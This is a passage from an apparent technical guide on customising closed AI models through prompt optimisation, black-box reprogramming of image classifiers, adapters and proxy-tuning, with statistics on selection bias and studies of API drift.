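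| IFBench (precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA beat reinforcement learning with GRPO on five of the six tasks and by six points on average. The paper's "up to 35x fewer rollouts" refers to IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. GEPA's full rollout budget averaged about a sixth of GRPO's. The comparison covers only one small model, and GRPO was clearly better on AIME. The more relevant result for customers of closed models is that GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0 to 65.2, while a later version of MIPRO reached 58.7.

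Studies from 2026 confirm that prompt optimisation can help, but they cast doubt on how much of the gain depends on GEPA's added complexity. In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) reran GEPA on the same six tasks with GPT-4.1-mini and got a similar gain, from 50.2 to 61.1. Chen then tried a much simpler method, which shows a model some random examples, asks it to write a prompt, and keeps the prompt if it does better on validation cases. This also averaged 61.1, but used 55% fewer trial runs and cost $7.70 instead of $11.34. GEPA scored six points higher on HotpotQA and nearly five higher on LiveBench-Math, while the simple method did better on the instruction-following, privacy and evidence tasks. These were mostly single runs, so the averages might not tie if the experiment were repeated.

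Giummarra and colleagues found that GEPA raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 5.6 points for DeepSeek and 7.6 for Qwen, but helped neither model on HotpotQA. The HotpotQA result conflicts less than it seems to with Agrawal and colleagues' original result, because the setups differed. In the original, the model had to write its own search queries, and the optimised prompt told it to search for whatever the first search had missed. Giummarra and colleagues supplied the paragraphs, so there were no searches to improve, and their one-line prompt already scored about 82.

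Lesort and colleagues tested six optimisers on eight models using chess puzzles, for about $800 in total. Four models improved significantly with at least one optimiser. The largest gain was 7.6 points, for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite with SIMBA. None of the six optimisers raised GPT-5.6 Luna's average score.

Given these results, a developer should try the simple method first and use GEPA if the task has several steps and the failures come with informative feedback. GEPA may add little to a good hand-written prompt. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), it raised such a prompt's scores on two measures by 1.5 and 2.8 points and made the prompt 4.5 times longer.

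### Why the best of thirty prompts looks too good

Suppose the garden centre compares thirty prompts on 200 labelled emails, and each would be right 80% of the time in the long run. The standard error of each score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.028

or 2.8 points. The highest of thirty independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.04 standard errors above the mean. The winner will therefore score about 80 + 2.04 × 2.8 ≈ 86%, and the centre will see a six-point improvement that does not exist.

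In practice the excess is usually smaller, because all the prompts are tested on the same emails and most of them tend to get a confusing email wrong. If the scores have a correlation of ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.5, it is about four points.

The remedy is to test the winner on emails that were not used to choose it. Its luck on the first 200 does not carry over, so its expected score on 200 new ones is 80%. A single test of that size is still noisy, with 95% of results falling between about 74.5% and 85.5%.

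To decide whether to replace the old prompt, the centre should run both prompts on the new emails and count those that only one prompt gets right. If the new prompt alone is right on b of n emails and the old one alone on c, the gain in accuracy is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of about √(b + c)/n. In Giummarra and colleagues' test of Qwen on 250 mathematics problems, GEPA's prompt alone was right on 22 and the original alone on 3. This gain of 7.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2, is very unlikely to be luck. Smaller gains take more data to detect. If exactly one of the centre's two prompts were right on 10% of emails, the centre would need about 870 new emails for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of three points.

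Optimisers face the same problem at every step. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates that a revision truly worse than the current prompt by one standard error of the comparison has a 16% chance of looking better. When it does, the measurement overstates its merit by 1.53 standard errors on average.

The size of the effect varies across real searches. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for eleven open models on mathematics and law questions. Winning prompts scored 0.7 to 0.9 points higher, on average, when tested on the questions used to select them than when selected on one half of the questions and tested on the other. Giummarra and colleagues found a much larger gap with SkillOpt, an optimiser that edits a document of advice for the model. On HotpotQA with Qwen, its one accepted edit raised the selection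 score by 15.6 points but lowered the test score by 3.2.

A gap between validation and test scores can have causes other than luck. In Chen's experiments, the best prompt for GPT-4.1-mini on IFBench scored 96.7% on validation cases and 51.5% on test cases. With the 20 candidate prompts and 30 validation cases that Chen's budget implies, luck would explain only about 17 points of this 45-point gap. The validation cases were probably easier than the test cases or of a different kind. The garden centre would have the same problem if it chose a prompt using December emails and then used it in the spring planting season.

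*HALLMARK* (2026), a study of AI tools that check citations, warns that a proposer shown individual failures can write details of those cases into the prompt. The test cases therefore have to stay out of the whole loop, and a person should read the final prompt. If the developer tries more prompts after a disappointing test result and tests again on the same cases, those cases have become part of the selection and the developer needs a new test set.

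### Black-box tuning of continuous prompts

All these methods search through possible wordings. The model converts each token of a prompt into a list of numbers. A continuous prompt is a set of such lists chosen directly, and they need not correspond to real words. In *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service*, Sun, Shao and colleagues (2022) showed how to find one without gradients.

Their prompt had 50 token positions with 1,024 numbers each, or 51,200 in total, which is far too many to adjust by trial and error. They therefore searched over a list z of only 500 numbers and expanded it with a fixed random matrix A:

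p = Az + p₀

Here p₀ is a starting prompt, made from randomly chosen tokens in the basic version. In each round, the search method, CMA-ES, draws 20 values of z from a normal distribution and sends the resulting prompts to the model with the training examples. It measures how much probability the model assigns to the right labels, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the values that did best. A limit of 8,000 API calls allows 400 rounds.

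The team tested this on RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, with 16 training examples per class. Across seven tasks it averaged 73.0, against 62.6 for a hand-written prompt, 59.4 for in-context examples and 78.9 for fine-tuning all the weights. It scored higher than fine-tuning, at 83.9, only when it began the three tasks that compare two sentences with a prompt already trained on a large public dataset of such comparisons. The fine-tuned model did not get this extra training.

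Most commercial APIs cannot run black-box tuning because they accept text or tokens and convert them to embedding vectors themselves, with no way to submit a continuous prompt. Cost is a smaller obstacle. If each of 8,000 calls processed 32 training examples of about 100 tokens each, including the prompt, the total would be about 26 million tokens, or $26 at $1 per million. Someone who runs an open-weight model can supply a continuous prompt but can also compute gradients, so the method is mainly useful when there is enough memory to run the model but not to train it.

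### What prompts cannot do

The instructions, examples, passages, question and answer must all fit in the context window, which is the most text a model can handle at once. Its size depends on the model and the service. Giummarra and colleagues ran DeepSeek with a window of 250,000 tokens and Qwen with one of 32,768. A hundred product pages of 500 tokens each would fit in DeepSeek's window but not in Qwen's.

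Longer prompts raise the input cost of every call, but they may lower the total cost by shortening the answers. In Giummarra and colleagues' mathematics test with Qwen, GEPA's prompt raised average input from 163 tokens to 1,414 and cut average output from about 1,220 to 840, so total token use rose by 63%. If output tokens cost four times as much as input tokens, as they roughly do for GPT-4.1-mini, the bill would still fall by about 5%. A developer can also trim an optimised prompt and check how much performance it loses. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) does this systematically by generating shorter versions and keeping those with the best score for their length.

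Prompts mostly draw on abilities the model already has. *LittleLearner* (2026) tested a 5-billion-parameter model trained only on primary-school material. Worked solutions in the prompt helped it slightly with primary-school mathematics and not at all with more advanced topics. In *HALLMARK*, optimising the prompt with GEPA made Claude Haiku 4.5 better at checking citations, but frontier models still did better with the ordinary prompt. If good examples and the right documents do not help, switching to a stronger model will probably help more than rewording the prompt further.

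A prompt tuned for one model may also fail on another. Lesort and colleagues tested optimised chess prompts on models they weren't made for. Of 49 pairings of prompt and model, 31 did better than with the basic prompt and 16 did worse. The prompt that greatly improved Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite's results worsened those of five of the seven other models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved prompts among eleven models and found an average accuracy loss of 1.4%. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), hand-written prompts beat transferred GEPA prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

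Some prompts also work on models other than the one they were developed on. Prompts that Agrawal and colleagues optimised on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by nine points, and *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) found that few-shot prompts cut down to a minimum usually still worked on other open models. Developers cannot tell in advance whether a prompt will transfer, so they should test it again against the plain starting prompt whenever the model changes, including when the provider updates it.

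## Adding trainable parts around a frozen model

A developer can also train a small component and connect it to a paid model whose weights stay fixed. The component can change the model's input or process its output. The developer holds the component's weights and can train them with ordinary tools unless a gradient has to pass back through the paid model. In that case, the developer has to estimate the gradient from queries, which can take hundreds of thousands of API calls.

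### How to reuse a classifier for a new task

In *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020) used only queries to turn classifiers of everyday photographs into medical classifiers. They call the method black-box adversarial reprogramming (BAR). "Adversarial" refers to research on attacks, which had shown that small changes to an image can control a classifier's answer. An earlier form of reprogramming had made an object classifier count squares, but it needed the model's gradients.

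One of the tasks was to recognise autism from brain scans. Each scan came as a 200 × 200 grid showing how closely activity in different brain regions rose and fell together. The classifier knew 1,000 everyday categories, such as animals and household objects, but no medical conditions. BAR adapts it in four steps:

1. Put the grid in the centre of a larger picture, for example 299 × 299 pixels, and fill the border with a trainable pattern P = tanh(W ⊙ M). W holds the trainable numbers. M is 1 in the border and 0 over the grid, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. Every scan gets the same border.
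2. Assign several old labels to each new class. The average score for tench, goldfish and hammerhead shark might become the score for "autism".
3. Send a batch of 20 bordered scans to the model and compute the loss f(W), which is low when the right classes get high scores.
4. Estimate how the loss depends on W, adjust W to reduce it, and repeat with the next batch.

The old labels don't need to be related in meaning to the new ones, because training adjusts the border until the model labels autism scans as fish. The choice of labels still affects accuracy. Tsai and colleagues ran the scans through the model before training and assigned each new class the old labels that the model already tended to give it. This was 3 to 5 points more accurate than assigning labels at random.

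The estimate in step 4 is

ḡ(W) = (1/q) Σⱼ b · [f(W + βUⱼ) − f(W)] / β · Uⱼ

Here q is the number of random directions tried, and j runs from 1 to q. Each Uⱼ is a random vector with as many entries as W, scaled to length 1. The step size β is 0.01. The fraction measures how steeply the loss rises in direction Uⱼ, and multiplying by Uⱼ turns that slope into a vector. On average this vector is only 1/d of the true gradient, where d is the number of entries in W, so Tsai and colleagues set the constant b to d. They then subtract a small multiple of ḡ from W. Each image needs q + 1 calls, one with the current border and one for each direction.

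The gradient estimate is very rough. In a 299 × 299 colour picture with a 200 × 200 centre, the border has n = 148,203 adjustable values. When the number of directions, q, is much smaller than n, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(q/n). With 25 directions the cosine is 0.013, so the two are almost at right angles. Training still makes progress because the random errors of many steps tend to cancel while the small correct parts add up.

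Image files usually store 256 levels per colour, and a step of β = 0.01 spread over the whole picture changes a typical value by about 1/400 of a level. Saving the file erases most of that change, so a developer sending ordinary images needs a larger β.

Reprogramming depends on features the model has already learned. It usually fails on networks with random weights, according to *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails* (2021). It works best when the same change to the input moves most images' scores in the same direction, because one pattern has to work for every image, according to *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022). That paper also tests a way for providers to recognise reprogramming queries.

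### Results on medical images

Tsai and colleagues tested BAR on three medical tasks. The table gives the accuracies with ResNet 50, a common image network. The last column gives the accuracy of reprogramming with true gradients, which an API customer could not do.

| Task | Training / test images | Trained from scratch | Fine-tuned | BAR | With true gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autism, two classes | About 930 / 104, in ten different splits | 51.6% | 52.9% | 70.3% | 73.0% |
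| Diabetic eye disease, five grades | 3,000 / 2,400 | 73.4% | 76.6% | 79.3% | 80.5% |
| Skin lesions, seven types | 7,800 / 780 | 72.1% | 76.9% | 81.7% | 82.1% |

BAR came within three points of reprogramming with true gradients on every task, which is impressive given how rough its estimates are. Its lead over fine-tuning is less convincing. Fine-tuning was a weak baseline on the autism scans, where it barely beat guessing while a method designed for such data reached 69.4%. Tsai and colleagues also trained every model without the usual augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Earlier work on eye disease had reached 81.4% by fine-tuning ResNet 50 with augmentation, two points above BAR.

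### Commercial services and the cost of queries

Tsai and colleagues also reprogrammed image-recognition services from Clarifai and Microsoft. Clarifai's moderation model had five labels, such as "gore" and "safe", and its model for explicit images had two. They used Microsoft's service to train a model to recognise 43 traffic signs, then treated that model as a black box.

| Original task → new task | Directions (q) | Calls | Accuracy | Cost |
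|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai, explicit images → autism | 25 | 24,000 | 65.7% | $23.20 |
| Clarifai, moderation → autism | 15 | 11,900 | 65.1% | $13.52 |
| Clarifai, moderation → autism | 25 | 23,800 | 67.3% | $23.04 |
| Clarifai, moderation → eye disease | 25 | 26,400 | 72.8% | $31.68 |
| Microsoft, traffic signs → autism | 1 | 1,860 | 48.2% | $3.72 |
| Microsoft, traffic signs → autism | 5 | 5,580 | 62.3% | $11.16 |
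| Microsoft, traffic signs → autism | 10 | 10,230 | 67.8% | $20.46 |

Getting a traffic-sign classifier to sort brain scans is remarkable, but the autism results come from a test set of 104 scans. The standard error is about 4.6 points, so the differences between 65% and 68% mean little. The eye-disease result is slightly below the 73.4% that ResNet 50 reached when trained from scratch, although that network had twice as many training images.

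The bills were low because training was short. The Microsoft runs amount to a single pass over 930 training scans: with 10 directions, 930 × 11 = 10,230 calls. Longer training costs much more. Suppose the garden centre wants to recognise leaf diseases and has 1,000 labelled photographs. With 25 random directions plus one base query per image, and 20 passes over the data, it needs

1,000 × (25 + 1) × 20 = 520,000 calls

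The 520,000 calls would cost $520 to $1,040 at $1 to $2 per thousand, roughly what Clarifai and Microsoft charged in these tests, and would take six days at one call per second. Checking 200 held-out photographs after each pass adds only 4,000 calls. The centre would still pay for one call per customer photograph afterwards, because the model stays with the provider.

A developer without labelled images can adjust the pattern as new images arrive so that the model's answers become more decisive. The usual measure is the entropy −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is lowest when one class gets all the probability. In *Adapting in the Dark*, Zhang and colleagues allowed zeroth-order methods 16 queries per test image to do this. At that rate, 50,000 customer photographs a month would require 800,000 calls. This method can also make the model more confident in wrong answers.

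### When the service returns only labels

With label-only access, a small step usually leaves every label unchanged, so f(W + βU) equals f(W) and the estimated gradient is exactly zero. When a label flips, the loss jumps, and dividing by the small β makes the estimate huge. Larger steps and bigger batches make label changes more common, but larger steps make the estimate less accurate and bigger batches require more calls. Rounded scores cause a milder version of this problem. If the API rounds to two decimals, a rise from 0.811 to 0.814 disappears.

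A developer with label-only access should first try relabelling. The garden centre sends each training photograph once and counts how often the model returns each of its original labels for each disease. If most of the photographs labelled "cauliflower" show mildew, the app can display "mildew" in place of "cauliflower". This takes 1,000 calls and no training. It can't distinguish two diseases that receive the same label, but its accuracy provides a baseline that reprogramming should exceed.

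### BlackVIP

*BlackVIP* (Oh, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) gives every image its own pattern, produced by a small network on the developer's computer called the Coordinator. The Coordinator's frozen, freely available encoder summarises the image, and its tiny decoder turns the summary into a faint pattern covering the whole image. Training adjusts about 9,000 values, compared with 37,000 for BAR in the same tests.

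BlackVIP estimates gradients from two calls per image, however many values there are:

ĝ = [L(φ + cΔ) − L(φ − cΔ)] / (2c) · Δ⁻¹

φ is the list of trainable values, L the loss, c the step size, and Δ a list of random values, for example +1s and −1s. Δ⁻¹ contains the reciprocal of each entry in Δ. An estimate from a single random direction is noisy, so BlackVIP carries part of the previous update into each new one and estimates the gradient at the point that part alone would reach. This correction raised accuracy on satellite photographs from 69.4% to 73.1%.

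Oh and colleagues mainly tested BlackVIP on CLIP, a model that compares an image with written class names, so it can attempt new classes without training. With 16 training images per class, BlackVIP raised average accuracy across 14 datasets from 57.6% to 64.0%. BAR reached 61.4%, and a pattern trained with true gradients reached 71.1%. BlackVIP helped most on tasks CLIP did badly, such as reading house numbers (18.1% to 44.3%) and counting objects (14.5% to 36.8%). On Flowers102, accuracy fell slightly, from 71.3% to 70.6%, so BlackVIP would not have helped the garden centre name flowers.

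A pattern made for each image helps most when objects appear in different places. In one test with a digit at the edge of the picture and a decoy in the centre, BlackVIP reached 69.1% accuracy and BAR 34.0%. Oh and colleagues also report that training with 10,000 queries, costing $12 at Clarifai's prices, roughly doubled the unadapted model's accuracy in one test.

### A 2026 challenge to adapting by repeated queries

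In *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally*, Zhang and colleagues found that BAR and BlackVIP barely improved GPT-4o's performance on EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs in ten land-use classes. They used 160 training images and 8,100 test images. Their method, AReS, queries the service once per training image and then adapts a local model. The costs below cover both training and testing.

| Method | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o cost | Clarifai accuracy | Clarifai cost |
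|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 59.4% | $14.60 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| BAR | 59.1% | $72.20 | 68.1% | $48.10 |
| BlackVIP | 60.1% | $101.00 | 72.1% | $67.30 |
| AReS | 87.2% | $0.30 | 83.2% | $0.20 |

BlackVIP gained 0.7 points on GPT-4o, while AReS gained 27.8. Zhang and colleagues attribute BlackVIP's small gain to the model's robustness. When they showed GPT-4o a flower with a pattern added, its written explanation mentioned the alteration but still described the flower's main features correctly. If the pattern doesn't affect the model's output, the optimiser has no signal for improving the pattern.

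Two features of the experiment may also have limited BlackVIP's accuracy. GPT-4o did not return class probabilities, so Zhang and colleagues asked it to write a confidence between 0 and 1 for each class. If it writes 0.8 for two slightly different images, the estimated gradient is zero, even if the model's internal probabilities changed. The training budget was also small. At the price implied by the test costs, the $86.40 spent on training BlackVIP paid for about 48,000 calls. A larger budget might not have helped, though. On LLaVA, an open model that handles images and text, BlackVIP used about ten million calls and finished at 39.4%, below the 40.1% LLaVA scored without adaptation.

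*Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (2025), a survey that shares an author with the AReS paper, also notes that zeroth-order methods may need many queries and be unstable. But the Clarifai results, in which BlackVIP beat BAR by four points, show that these methods can still improve a conventional classifier.

### How AReS works

AReS needs a free image network that the developer can run, such as ViT-B/16. It has three stages:

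1. Send each training image to the service once and record the probabilities pₖ for its classes. Freeze the local network and train a new final layer to produce similar probabilities p̂ₖ, by minimising −Σₖ pₖ ln p̂ₖ. Zhang and colleagues call this priming.
2. Train a border pattern on the local model, using the developer's own labels and exact gradients. If the service has its own fixed labels, estimate from the training images how likely each new class is given each old label.
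3. Classify new images with the local model and the pattern, without calling the service.

Priming needs no labels from the developer, so the garden centre could also use unlabelled photographs. In the EuroSAT tests, adding unlabelled images steadily improved the results. However, the local model does not benefit from later improvements to the service unless the developer repeats the queries.

AReS makes far fewer calls than BAR or BlackVIP. Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on ten datasets with CLIP as the service and 16 training images per class, or 16,704 images in total. AReS made 16,704 calls, one for each image. Including calls for testing, BAR made about 613 million and BlackVIP about 754 million. The next table shows six of the datasets. The column "local pattern only" gives results for the same kind of local network with its original labels and no help from the service.

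| Dataset | Service, unadapted | BlackVIP | Local pattern only | AReS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 71.3% | 70.6% | 55.0% | 86.6% |
| EuroSAT (satellite photographs) | 47.9% | 73.3% | 70.6% | 85.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 17.9% | 44.4% | 28.4% | 63.2% |
| Pets | 89.1% | 89.1% | 70.7% | 88.9% |
| Food | 85.9% | 85.9% | 18.0% | 68.8% |
| Cars | 65.2% | 65.4% | 5.7% | 43.2% |
| Average of all ten | 57.2% | 62.9% | 38.2% | 65.4% |

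The local model scored 17 points lower on Food and 22 points lower on Cars than using the service as is. Its features were apparently not fine enough to tell apart 101 dishes or 196 kinds of car. Reprogramming had little to offer on these tasks anyway, since even with full access to the service's gradients, a trained pattern lowered accuracy on Food to 81.6% and raised it on Cars by only one point.

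Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest choosing between the local model and the unadapted service for each task, which raised the average to 69.3%. The garden centre could do the same by testing both on labelled photographs not used in training. A specialised service may also be hard to imitate. When the service was a model trained on skin diseases and the local network had been trained only on ordinary photographs, AReS improved on the service by 1.1 points.

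Much of AReS's success comes from the developer's own labels. The 27.8-point gain on GPT-4o compares a method trained on 160 labelled images with a model that had seen none of them. On the same benchmark, a local network with a trained pattern and a new final layer reached 80.1% without an API. AReS reached 85.7% with CLIP as the service and 87.2% with GPT-4o, so the service's answers added roughly six or seven points. BlackVIP was more accurate than AReS with four training images per class (69.3% to 66.1%), but AReS was more accurate with 32 (91.6% to 72.9%).

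AReS's accuracy also depends on how much detail the service returns. On EuroSAT, it fell from 85.7% to 80.1% when the service returned only the top label and its score. With the label alone, it fell to 70.7%, so querying the service gave almost no improvement over a local pattern trained without it.

Zhang and colleagues support the method with a theorem that the local model's loss exceeds the service's by at most ε if the logits of the two models differ by at most ε on average. But the theorem assumes that the logits stay this close after each model gets its own best pattern, and whether they do is most of what a developer would want to know. The results on Food and Cars show that the gap can be large.

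AReS trains a model on the provider's answers, as someone copying the provider's model without permission would, so a developer should check that the contract allows this before sending any images.

### Training a classifier on the service's output

If the provider sells embeddings, training a new final layer on them is usually the best place to start, because no gradient has to pass through the paid model. Training on the garden centre's 1,000 leaf photographs would take 1,000 calls instead of 520,000, and each customer photograph would then take one more call.

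A developer who gets only scores can train a classifier on those instead, for example on the logarithms of all 1,000 class probabilities. This takes the same number of calls but usually gives the classifier less information. The scores reflect differences that matter for the model's original classes, so two leaf diseases may produce nearly the same scores.

### Choosing among a text model's answers

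For text models, Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *BBox-Adapter*, place a trained component after the model. The service writes several candidate answers, and a small language model on the developer's side scores them and picks the best. The service only has to return text. The combined system aims for

p(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) · exp(g(x, y))

where x is the question, y an answer, p₀ the service's probability of writing it, and g the adapter's score. The developer does not need to know p₀, because asking the service for answers already draws them according to it.

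Training compares a good answer y₊ with answers the system wrote itself, and minimises

−g(x, y₊) + ln Σₖ exp(g(x, yₖ))

where the sum covers the good answer and its competitors. This raises the good answer's score relative to the others. The adapter then helps produce new answers, which become the competitors in the next round. The good answers can come from people or from a stronger model.

In use, the adapter can choose among complete answers or guide the writing sentence by sentence. When it works sentence by sentence, the service generates several continuations of each partial answer, and the adapter keeps the best three partial answers. The table shows results for GPT-3.5 Turbo on StrategyQA, which tests multi-step reasoning about general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

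| Version | StrategyQA accuracy | Training cost | Cost per 1,000 questions | GSM8K accuracy | Training cost | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 66.6% | None | $0.41 | 67.5% | None | $1.22 |
| Fine-tuned by the provider | 76.9% | $153.00 | $7.50 | 69.9% | $216.50 | $28.30 |
| Adapter, complete answers | 69.9% | $2.77 | $2.20 | 71.1% | $7.54 | $3.10 |
| Adapter, sentence by sentence | 71.6% | $3.48 | $5.37 | 74.3% | $11.58 | $12.46 |

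The adapter was far cheaper to train than the fine-tuned model and did better on mathematics, but it did worse on StrategyQA. It also raised the cost per question, because the service had to generate several candidates. Choosing among complete answers cost about 2.5 to 5.4 times as much as using the unadapted model, and choosing sentence by sentence cost 10 to 13 times as much. The main comparison doesn't include a majority vote among the same number of answers, which might have achieved part of the gain in mathematics without any training. Training clearly mattered on StrategyQA, where an untrained adapter gave worse results than no adapter.

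An adapter of this kind can only choose from what the service writes. If the service gets a question right 10% of the time, eight independent attempts will include at least one right answer 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸). If it never writes the right answer, scoring cannot help. Sun and colleagues also took adapters trained with GPT-3.5 and used them with Mixtral-8×7B, an open-weight model. The adapters raised its score by 9.3 points on a test of truthful answers but by only 0.15 points on GSM8K.

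### Proxy-tuning

Proxy-tuning changes the probability of each token instead of choosing among finished answers. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, take a small open model, fine-tune a copy of it, and add the difference between the two to the large model's logits:

s = s_large + (s_tuned − s_untuned)

Softmax turns the result into probabilities for the next token. If fine-tuning made the small model much more likely to write "however", the large model becomes more likely to write it too. Full log-probabilities work as well as logits, since the two differ only by a constant that cancels in the softmax.

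The main tests used Llama 2, with a large model of 70 billion parameters and small ones of 7 billion. On average, proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the untuned large model and the version its makers had tuned for chat, but results varied widely by task. On mathematics problems, the score rose from 9.6% to 32.0%, far short of the tuned large model's 51.8%. The share of answers that were truthful and informative reached 85.1%, above the tuned large model's 79.6%. On one of two programming tests, the combination scored 50.6%, lower than the 53.6% the small tuned model scored alone.

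Proxy-tuning needs a score for every token in the vocabulary, but commercial services that return log-probabilities typically offer only the top few. The method sometimes has to promote tokens to which the large model gives very low probabilities, and these are missing from such a short list. When Liu and colleagues tried it on GPT-3.5, the API returned only five log-probabilities per position, so they had to limit the test to multiple-choice questions about recent news, where only the letters A to D mattered. Accuracy rose only from 54.2% to 56.5%, even though they had trained the small model on articles retrieved for those questions.

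Longer answers also require an API that can continue a partial reply, because the developer has to combine the scores and choose each token before requesting the next. A 300-token answer would take 300 calls. With a 500-token prompt, the service would process about 195,000 input tokens instead of 500, which would cost roughly $0.19 per answer at $1 per million input tokens.

The standard method also needs the models to share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this restriction by converting each model's predictions into next-byte predictions. It used two small OLMo 2 models to steer Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different vocabulary, and the combination did better than both Llama alone and the small tuned model. The method still needs the large model's probabilities, so it mainly suits people who run open-weight models.

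### A small model that writes advice

A trainable component can also write part of the prompt. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains a small open-weight model to read each question and write advice for the paid model. The paid model answers with the advice in its prompt, and a program scores the answer. Reinforcement learning then makes useful advice more likely. The advisor learns only from the scores, so no gradient has to pass through the paid model. In a version for harder tasks, the paid model first attempts an answer, the advisor comments on it, and the paid model then revises it.

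Training an advisor on 200 examples, with 20 passes over the data and 8 attempts per example in each pass, takes 32,000 calls. Asawa and colleagues estimated that this would cost thousands of dollars with a frontier model, so they trained advisors with cheaper models and then used them with frontier models. An advisor trained with GPT-4.1 mini raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on tax calculations from 67.2% to 85.6%. The test set had only 25 problems, so the gain amounts to between four and five more correct answers.

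The advisor's training was essential. With GPT-4.1 mini, an untrained advisor lowered accuracy on the tax problems from 64.8% to 52.0%, while the trained one raised it to 76.8%. Stronger models may benefit less from the advice. In translation from Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, an advisor raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33.1 to 45.8 but GPT-5's only from 46.2 to 47.8.

### Access and calls compared

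The table assumes 1,000 training examples for each method and 20 passes for the methods that query repeatedly. Twenty passes is optimistic for BlackVIP, which took around 100 million calls on Flowers102 in Zhang and colleagues' runs.

| Trainable part | What the API must return | Calls to train | Calls per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAR border, 25 directions | Class scores | 520,000 | 1 |
| BlackVIP Coordinator | Class scores | 40,000 | 1 |
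| AReS local model | Class scores | 1,000 | None |
| Classifier on embeddings | Embeddings | 1,000 | 1 |
| BBox-Adapter | Text | Several thousand per round | Several |
| Proxy-tuning | Scores for the whole vocabulary | None | 1 per token |
| Advisor, 8 attempts per example | Text | 160,000 | 1 or more |

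## Testing a customised system and coping with changes to the API

A customised system can stop working even if its developer changes nothing, because the provider may change the model or the software that runs it. The developer can detect this only from the model's answers, so testing has to continue after launch.

### What the developer cannot see

A good score on a published test may only show that the questions were in the model's training data, a problem called contamination. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) listed it in a talk as one of three hard problems in evaluating language models. Developers cannot search a closed model's training data, but they can write their own tests. The garden centre can build its tests from customers' emails that it has never published, preferably ones that arrived after the model's release.

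The API's confidence scores also need checking. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. To check this, the centre has to collect labelled emails on which the model reported about 90% confidence and count the correct answers. A hundred such emails give an estimate of the accuracy with a standard error of about three percentage points. The result may no longer hold after the model changes.

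### How commercial classifiers changed

To measure such changes, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *HAPI*, collected 1,761,417 answers from services run by Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and others. They sent the same images, recordings and texts to each service two or three times between 2020 and 2022. Performance changed in more than 60% of the 63 combinations of service and dataset. Google's image service, for example, got 1% worse on one set of photographs while getting 3.7% better on another.

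Many answers can change even when accuracy changes little. On 2,000 recordings of spoken digits, IBM's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 78.0% between 2020 and 2021, but 20.6% of its answers changed. Microsoft's accuracy on the same recordings fell from 82.7% to 81.1%, while its average confidence in the answers that stayed the same rose by 31.7 points. A developer who sent low-confidence answers to a person for review would probably have sent fewer, even though the service had become slightly less accurate.

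### ChatGPT and the prime numbers

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, the best-known study of change in language models. One task was to say whether a number was prime, and the first version of the paper used only primes. The June version of GPT-4 did far worse than the March version, and many readers concluded that OpenAI had made it less capable.

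In their essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test measured which answer each version tended to give. When they tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". In most cases, neither version checked the possible factors.

The revised paper used 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the June version answered "composite" 98.7% of the time. The March version probably did better on this test than in the essay because of the composites chosen. Narayanan and Kapoor used only composites with no factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000, of which about 95% have a factor below 30. More than half are even, and the March version could recognise even numbers as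 composite.

The March version therefore had some skill with easy numbers, but GPT-4's fall in accuracy in June looks like a change in behaviour. In March, asking for step-by-step reasoning had raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. The June version left out the reasoning even when asked for it, and the average length of its answers fell from 638 characters to 4. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2% over the same period.

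A change in a model's behaviour can harm developers as much as a loss of capability, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. The June GPT-4 also added text around its code, so software that tried to run its answers directly would have failed even if the code was correct. But OpenAI offered the March and June versions separately, and a developer who had selected the March version by date could have kept using it until OpenAI retired it.

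### Is the named model the one that answers?

Later studies tested whether a service keeps returning the same model under one name. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers from two sources and measure how much they differ:

D = (average match within sample 1) + (average match within sample 2) − 2 × (average match between samples)

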